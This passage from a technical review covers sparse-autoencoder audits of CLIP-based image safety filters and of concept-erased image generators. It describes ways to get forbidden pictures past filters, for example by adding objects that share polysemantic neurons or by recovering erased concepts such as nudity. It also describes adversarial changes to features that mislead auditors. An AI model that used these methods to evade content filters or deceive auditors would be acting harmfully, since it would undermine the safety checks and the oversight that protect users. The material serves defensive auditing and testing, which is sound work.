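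### Fine-tuning with features as a constraint

An operator may also want to fine-tune CLIP for a particular job. This often improves accuracy on pictures like those in the training set but reduces it on others. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent the loss with a method called SAE-FT. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP embeddings and froze it. During fine-tuning, let Δr be the change in a picture's embedding, Δs the change in its feature strengths, and D the dictionary. SAE-FT minimises:

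classification error + λ₁|Δr − DΔs|² + λ₂ × (average strength of newly active features)

The middle term penalises changes that the dictionary cannot express. The last term discourages adding features that were absent from the picture's original embedding, but lets existing features become stronger or weaker. For example, the original model classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" feature was stronger and the "schooner" feature weaker, and the model classified the picture correctly.

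The table compares SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning, a plain penalty on |Δr|², and WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Accuracy on shifted pictures is averaged over four sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and difficult photographs. The last two columns show how well the original dictionary still works.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted pictures | Unexplained variance | Original features kept |
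|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 43% |
| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 78% |

SAE-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points on shifted pictures, but it beat the plain penalty, which uses no features, by only 0.1. That margin is no more than the variation between SAE-FT's training runs. Its lead was larger on wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, with an F1 of 38.1 against 34.7, though its results there also varied more. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over direct penalties marginal and put more emphasis on being able to see and control what changes.

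These tests also measure robustness to distribution shift rather than to attack, since nobody chose each sketch to fool the model being tested. SAE-FT might help a filter recognise nudity in a painting, but the tests give no reason to expect the filter to withstand adversarial perturbations.

### When an audit expires

The same table shows that an audit can go out of date, because a dictionary made before fine-tuning may no longer fit the model afterwards. After ordinary fine-tuning, the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in embeddings that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, was 1.28. A value above 1 means that the reconstruction is worse than using one fixed vector for every picture. Only 19 percent of the original features were still active on the same pictures.

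The old findings may not hold even when the reconstruction is good. With the plain penalty, unexplained variance barely changed, but a third of the active features changed. In that case, the auditor can keep the dictionary but has to recalculate which features contribute to the filter's score.

Gentile and colleagues found that the directions in CLIP's attention heads stayed "remarkably stable" during fine-tuning, which seems to contradict this. However, they fine-tuned only two of the weight matrices in the last four layers, on small datasets of flowers, pets and birds, and compared the weights. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on ImageNet and compared its embeddings. Both results may be right, because small changes in many layers can add up to a large change in the embedding.

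How often an audit needs repeating therefore depends on which part of the filter the operator updates. Q16 and MultiHeaded leave CLIP frozen, so retraining their final step changes how much each feature contributes to the filter's decision but doesn't change the dictionary. Espresso fine-tunes CLIP, so a dictionary made for the original model may not fit the fine-tuned one.

### Auditing generators after concept erasure

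A model that no longer shows a concept in tests may still be able to produce it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for this in generators that other researchers had altered to stop drawing certain concepts. They began with pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and trained sparse autoencoders on the original generator's internal activity. For each feature i they calculated:

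Vᵢ = Aᵢ(1 − Rᵢ)

Here Aᵢ measures how consistently the feature responded to the concept in the original model, and Rᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that response remained after the alteration. A feature scores high if it responded consistently to the concept before the alteration and less afterwards. They combined the 10 highest-scoring features at each of three places in the network into a fixed direction and added it to the altered model's activity while it generated new scenes, without changing the prompts or weights.

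The tests covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations were suitable for the audit. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a paired statistical test supported the difference. Concepts were recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations, with 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted material. Nudity was recovered in all five altered models where it could be tested.

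The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing places in the network and counted a success under either one. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37. Results on the test scenes had also influenced some of the design, and the researchers call this part exploratory. When they fixed the method in advance and repeated one case, a cat removed by a technique called UCE, the detector found the cat in 7 of 48 pictures, against none with random features. This rate of about 15 percent, compared with 76 percent in the exploratory test, was too low to meet their own standard. In a pilot on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the result was 11 of 48, against 8 with random features.

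Detectors can also report an object when a picture shows only its texture, such as cat fur without a cat. In a small sample from the UCE case, people found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

Sparse features helped to find an effective direction. Averaged over the 67 cases, the detector found the concept 40 percent of the time with the direction made from sparse features, and 20 percent of the time with one made from the plain difference in average activity. The plain difference did better on artistic styles, however, with 37 percent compared to 24 percent. These experiments do not show how much the altered model remembers, because the added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt leaves it out.

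The procedure could be adapted to test an edited filter. Suppose an operator edits an encoder so that darkness no longer raises a weapons score, and the score stays level on a set of night pictures. The operator could compare feature strengths on matched day and night scenes before and after the edit to find the features it weakened, then add those features back at an earlier layer. If this raises the score more than adding random features does, the later layers can still pass the effect of darkness on to the score, and an unusual dark picture might bring the problem back. The test would not measure a bypass rate, because someone who uploads a picture cannot add features inside the encoder.

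### Sparse features against ordinary probes

Another way to use features is to build the classifier from them. A probe that relies on a few named features would be easier to audit than one that weights every entry of an embedding, and it might learn from fewer examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in language models on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

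For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these sparse probes with five standard methods trained on the model's ordinary activity. They also tested whether adding sparse probes to the standard methods would help in practice, using whichever method did best on validation data for each task. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance. Sparse probes gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

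They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature for weapons in photographs could likewise fail on drawings, even if its name were correct for every photograph an auditor had checked.

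The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. In a task that involved telling AI-written text from human-written text, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation. By examining it, Kantamneni and colleagues discovered that the AI texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human texts. They later found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most. They still see an advantage in sparse features, which can separate cues that an ordinary probe merges into one score.

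The reply *Position* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to find concepts nobody has thought of, and lists auditing and spurious correlations among the uses. It accepts that they may be worse for acting on concepts that people can name in advance. The same distinction applies to a safety filter, where the operator knows the forbidden categories and can train an ordinary probe on them, but the auditor does not know which irrelevant cues the probe has picked up.

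Later tests support the negative result on classification. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features are known. Ordinary probes trained to detect those features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The gap is therefore not just noise in language-model tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey from October, notes that more favourable studies need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because those studies used different features, classifiers and baselines. The baseline can matter a great deal. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined features across a whole text, sparse probes beat the baseline on 19.6 percent of tasks, but this fell to 8.7 percent when the baseline used a better way of combining the ordinary activity.

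There is less evidence for image encoders. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), linear probes on sparse features from CLIP and two other models distinguished 100 kinds of object, mostly with more than 85 percent accuracy. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that very sparse autoencoders gave better ImageNet classification when the researchers skipped the step that sets weak features to zero. That step makes the list of features short enough to read, but discards information that a classifier can use. An operator who wants both accuracy and an explanation can use an ordinary probe to make the decisions and use the sparse features to choose pictures for testing the probe.

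## Experiments that exploit or disturb the features themselves

The same list of influential features that helps an operator choose test pictures can help an attacker choose pictures that will pass the filter. An attacker can also change the features an auditor sees without changing the model's verdict. Researchers have tried both attacks, though not on a safety filter.

### Neurons with several meanings

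The features described above mostly come from word lists or extra training, but CLIP also has built-in units, the neurons in the feed-forward networks of its image encoder. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the picture and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response, to what the model has computed so far.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, wanted to describe what each neuron does. Neurons have almost no direct effect on the final embedding. Switching one off also reveals little, because other neurons hold the same information and make up for the loss. The researchers therefore followed only the part of a neuron's output that later attention heads pick up and carry to the embedding. If φ is that effect for a given picture, then:

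φ ≈ x r + b

Here r is a fixed direction in CLIP's shared space, x depends on the picture, and b is the neuron's average effect. A neuron therefore behaves much like a feature in a dictionary. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of pictures.

When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of a whole layer of neurons with this approximation, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. But in the layer where they measured it, a single direction explained only about 48 percent of the variation in a neuron's effect. The remaining variation evidently matters little for recognising ImageNet's objects, but it could matter for a safety filter.

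The vector r lies in the space that pictures share with text, so it can be described as a sum of phrases. The phrases for a single neuron often had little to do with one another, so the neurons are polysemantic. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. It took 128 phrases per neuron to approach the original accuracy, so any short label leaves a lot out.

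### Evasion through a shared neuron

If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, one of them can affect a score that is supposed to depend on the other. For example, Espresso blocks a picture when v · (û − â) is positive, where v is the picture's embedding and û and â are the embeddings of the unacceptable and acceptable phrases, scaled to length 1. Suppose this margin is 0.3 for a forbidden picture, and somebody adds a harmless object that activates a neuron with x = 1 and r · (û − â) = −0.4. The margin falls to −0.1 and the picture passes, even though the object is unrelated to either phrase.

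Espresso's rule partly protects against dilution, but not against a shared neuron. The same mechanism can also cause false alarms if a harmless object activates a neuron that points towards a forbidden concept.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary objects. For each of five pairs of classes, such as ships and trucks, they made pictures of one class that also contained things linked to the other through shared neurons. CLIP classified each picture as one of the two classes. They removed any picture that showed the wrong class or failed to show the right one, and repeated each test three times.

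The pictures fooled CLIP 5.3% to 22.7% of the time, depending on the pair. The average across the five pairs was 9.7%, or 6.5% without dogs and deer, the pair with the highest rate. The average was 0.6% when the researchers used randomly chosen neurons, and 2.1% when they ignored the neurons and chose words that CLIP places near the wrong class. Knowing about the neurons therefore helped, although for birds and frogs the advantage over choosing words this way was smaller than the variation between repeats.

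These rates are far below those of pixel attacks, which defeat the CLIP-based filters almost every time. But the pictures came from an image generator, so the attacker does not need to control individual pixels, and they contain no fine noise that resizing or compression might destroy. An attacker can also try more than once, and at a success rate of 5.7 percent, a dozen independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The rate for a safety filter could be higher or lower, since the test used a forced choice between two everyday objects.

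### Finding unexpected features first

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for similar problems in sparse autoencoder features from CLIP's last layer. To find which features influence a score, they estimated how much it would change if each feature were absent. For a dictionary of the final embedding, their estimate simplifies to:

R = (f / |x|) × (n · c − y × n · x / |x|)

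x is now the picture's embedding, f is the feature's strength, n is the feature's direction, and y is the picture's similarity to the concept c. Both n and c have length 1. The first term is the feature's contribution in the audit equation, and the second accounts for how the feature lengthens the embedding.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes. In the earlier weapons example, the estimate for the "dark scene" feature is −0.028, but removing that feature lowers the score by 0.025, so its real effect is positive. An auditor can use the estimate to rank thousands of features quickly, but should then remove the most important ones and recalculate the score.

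Dreyer and colleagues first measured how much each feature normally contributes to the score for each ImageNet class. They then took pictures that scored highly for a class without belonging to it, and flagged features that contributed over three standard deviations more than usual. After reviewing these by hand, they had 232 cases:

- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.
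- 57 involved misleading visual cues.
- 21 involved writing in the picture.

They also compared two ways of classifying pictures, which correspond to two designs of safety filter. Comparing pictures with phrases worked worse when words were ambiguous or the picture contained writing. Irrelevant visual cues more easily misled a linear classifier trained on embeddings. If the same holds for safety filters, auditors should first check stored phrases for other meanings of their words, and linear probes for accidental patterns in their training data.

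Their most complete example is a linear classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built on a medical version of CLIP. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" represented red or pink colouring in the background. When the researchers made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. They then retrained the classifier on embeddings with random amounts of the red direction added, so that redness no longer helped predict the answer. Reddening the pictures then reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

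This includes every step an auditor would hope for, from finding an irrelevant feature to confirming its effect on altered pictures and repairing the classifier. But until that repair is made, anyone aware of the finding knows that a red tint can make the classifier miss a melanoma.

### Who gains from the list

Keeping an audit secret does little good if an attacker can repeat it. CLIP's weights are public, so anyone can work out which concepts share a neuron. A finding about a private linear probe is harder to reproduce, because it also depends on the probe's weights. An operator therefore has more reason to withhold findings about the probe than about the encoder.

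The ease of repair also differs. The melanoma fix changed only the linear classifier, which takes little time to retrain. To separate two concepts that share a neuron, an operator would probably have to edit or fine-tune CLIP itself, and an attacker needs only one shared neuron that the operator hasn't fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the misleading pictures but did not test this. A dictionary made before fine-tuning may no longer fit the model afterwards.

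A private change to the encoder might make the attacker's public copy less useful. In language models, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that attacks developed on an original model worked less well on a version with a sparse autoencoder inserted. The protection was stronger when the autoencoder kept fewer features. But the tests were mostly of attacks transferred between the two versions, so they are little evidence about an attacker who has the modified model.

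Defenders can also use features to spot attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) identified 256 features at each of three layers of a vision-language model that were stronger in perturbed pictures than in clean ones. Its detector, SAEgis, counts how many of these features are active and flags a picture if the count exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 2 percent of clean pictures would be flagged.

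The average F1 was 97.3 percent when the features and test pictures came from the same collection, and 94.4 percent when they came from different ones. A similar detector that used the model's ordinary activity scored 98.0 and 82.2 percent, so the sparse features helped mainly when the collections differed. Reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures, so it was a poor warning sign.

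Half of the test pictures were attacks, which makes the detector look more practical than it would be on a real service. In the tests across collections, precision averaged 93.1 percent and recall 96.2 percent, which implies that the detector flagged about 7 percent of clean pictures. If one upload in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise more than 70 false alarms for each attack it caught. The paper also reports no test against an adaptive attacker who knows the chosen features and tries to keep them inactive.

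### When the features change and the model's answer does not

An attacker who can influence which features are active can also mislead an auditor. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in three language models. They changed a single token, meaning a word or part of a word, or added one at the end. The attacks had four aims:

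- make the whole set of active features differ from the original set
- make the whole set resemble that of an unrelated text
- switch one chosen feature on or off, without a target text
- switch one chosen feature on or off to match the unrelated text

They measured changes to the whole set by the share of the strongest features that stayed the same. In the main test, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original features to about 20 to 30 percent. Attacks that imitated an unrelated text could nearly double the overlap with that text's features. The researchers could also manipulate over 60 percent of the individual features they chose, and about 90 percent when trying to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only when trying to switch on the features that had been weakest in the original text, many of which probably never activate on any input.

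These rates are averages over every position where the attack could change the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better. Even a harmless change, replacing one word with a synonym, reduced the overlap to between 66 and 73 percent, although it never switched any of the chosen features on or off.

To see whether the attacks had changed the model's ordinary activity as well as its features, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on that activity. Each probe detected a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of cases that the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's activity therefore still contained this information, even though the features had changed greatly. This doesn't show that the probes are robust, because the attacks targeted the features. It also doesn't show that all of the model's activity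 stayed nearly the same, because each probe tests for only one property.

Features can change so easily partly because a sparse autoencoder has to leave most of them out. Suppose it keeps only the strongest feature, and two features with nearly the same direction have strengths of 0.51 and 0.49. A tiny change to the input can reverse their order, which completely changes the list of active features but hardly moves the rebuilt vector.

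No published study appears to have run the same test on CLIP. A fair version would have to hold the embedding nearly still, because adversarial inputs can shift CLIP's embeddings significantly, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, and new features may accurately describe an embedding that has moved a long way. A similarity filter's score would then barely change, since for embeddings scaled to length 1 it can't change by more than the distance between the old embedding and the new one. An attack of this kind could therefore change the features and mislead the auditor without getting any picture past the filter.

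### Different dictionaries from the same data

An auditor's explanation can also change without any attack. Sparse autoencoders start training from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared such pairs for language models. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction the feature adds. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared for a small model and 30 percent for a larger one, Llama 3 8B.

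Even with nine dictionaries trained for the small model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single dictionary probably misses features that an auditor would want to see. If an audit finds no feature for a forbidden category, the auditor should train another dictionary before concluding that the filter ignores that category.

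For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the activity of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature had a match in another dictionary about 75 percent of the time. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser, since it compared only the directions that features add.

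The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, were active less often and mattered less. To allow for their lower activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, yet this did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space in every run. The dictionaries apparently divided that region into features differently, as in the earlier two-number example, where the features could be "beach" and "dog" or the single feature "dog on a beach".

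Their remedy is to pool the features from many runs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new dictionary from those that recur most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's activity about as well as a normal one. However, a safety auditor using this method could discard features for rare kinds of harmful content as unstable, because they may be active too seldom to recur reliably.

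*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed another remedy for vision models, which requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of representative data points, with a small adjustment allowed in one version. The resulting dictionaries agreed more closely from run to run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that they agreed because every run had started from the same directions. They tested this on pictures of rabbits with the image encoder DINOv2. Lower distances mean that two dictionaries are more alike:

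| Training method | Distance between dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 |
| Archetypal without its constraint, shared start | 0.068 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 |

The shared start was enough to produce the agreement, and the archetypal constraint reduced it. In a language model, dictionaries with random starts also grew more alike during training without the constraint than with it. The picture test used only one class and one set of training choices, so the constraint may still help elsewhere. But the objection to the original evidence is convincing. Two auditors who use the same start can reproduce each other's dictionary, but their agreement is not evidence that its features are the right ones.

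Gentile and colleagues give this instability as one reason for using SITH. It takes its directions from CLIP's weights, so it finds essentially the same ones every time.

### General features that fall silent

A dictionary may contain a feature for weapons that stays inactive on a picture of a rifle because a narrower "rifle" feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption and proves that the usual training penalty encourages it.

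Suppose g is the direction for "weapon" and s is the direction for what distinguishes a rifle from other weapons. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. A picture of a rifle has the embedding g + s. If the dictionary has separate features for g and s, each has a strength of 1, so the total strength is 2. The dictionary could instead use one "rifle" feature in the direction (g + s)/√2, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the embedding perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty on total strength, and in it the "weapon" feature is inactive.

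The filter's score is unaffected. If its concept vector is g, the "rifle" feature now contributes exactly what "weapon" would have. An auditor who looked only at the "weapon" feature could wrongly conclude that the filter had missed the gun. Adding up the contributions of all weapon-related features would avoid this mistake, if the auditor can find and name them all.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in dictionaries trained on CLIP and two other image encoders. They linked general features to narrower ones that usually appeared with them, then checked whether their strengths rose and fell together. Besides the "hard" form, in which the general feature is inactive, they found a "soft" form in which it stays active but tends to weaken as the narrower one strengthens. An auditor who ranks features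 by strength could therefore underestimate the general concept in its clearest examples.

Nested dictionaries, including the type Zaigrajew and colleagues designed for CLIP, reduced the hard form but still showed the soft one. A design with a fixed hierarchy reliably made general and narrow features appear together, but its "narrow" features were often no more specific than the general ones. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent strengths might be more useful. They may also have undercounted the hard form, because for most designs they linked only features that often appeared together, so they would never have linked a fully silent general feature to the one that replaced it.

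Even a consistent hierarchy can group things oddly. One general feature in CLIP covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, apparently because English uses "pool" for both. A filter that relied on such a feature could confuse two things that look nothing alike.

### Testing the filter and its explanation separately

A filter can be fooled into passing a picture that its policy forbids without the explanation being wrong, and vice versa. An explanation is wrong if it misrepresents what the embedding contains or what affects the score. When a pixel attack removes most signs of a weapon from an embedding, an explanation that shows no weapon features may be right about the embedding, even though anyone can see the weapon in the picture.

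A test can separate these faults by adding a linear probe, as Li and colleagues did. For a weapons filter, the tester would train the probe to detect weapons from the same embedding, then attack pictures that the filter had correctly blocked. These are the main outcomes:

| Filter | Weapon features | Separate probe | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Active | Detects a weapon | None |
| Blocks | Silent | Detects a weapon | Explanation |
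| Passes | Active | Detects a weapon | Filter's decision rule |
| Passes | Silent | Detects a weapon | Decision rule and explanation |
| Passes | Silent | Misses the weapon | Encoder |

The last row is the least certain, because the attack may have fooled the probe while leaving other evidence of the weapon in the embedding. Training a new probe on attacked pictures would help check this.

An adaptive test requires an attacker who knows the encoder, the decision rule and the dictionary. One set of attacks should aim to get pictures past the filter, a second to suppress the weapon features while keeping the embedding almost unchanged, and a third to do both at once. Every attack should have the same limit on pixel changes, with random noise of the same size as a control. The tester would then report how often the filter passes a forbidden picture, and how often the explanation is wrong for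 blocked pictures and for passed ones.

The tester should repeat the analysis with a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, and count all weapon-related features together. Otherwise, ordinary instability or absorption could look like a successful attack on the explanation. A separate set of weapon pictures should also contain harmless objects that share neurons with other concepts. A pixel limit isn't meaningful for these pictures, so people would have to confirm that the weapon is still plainly visible.
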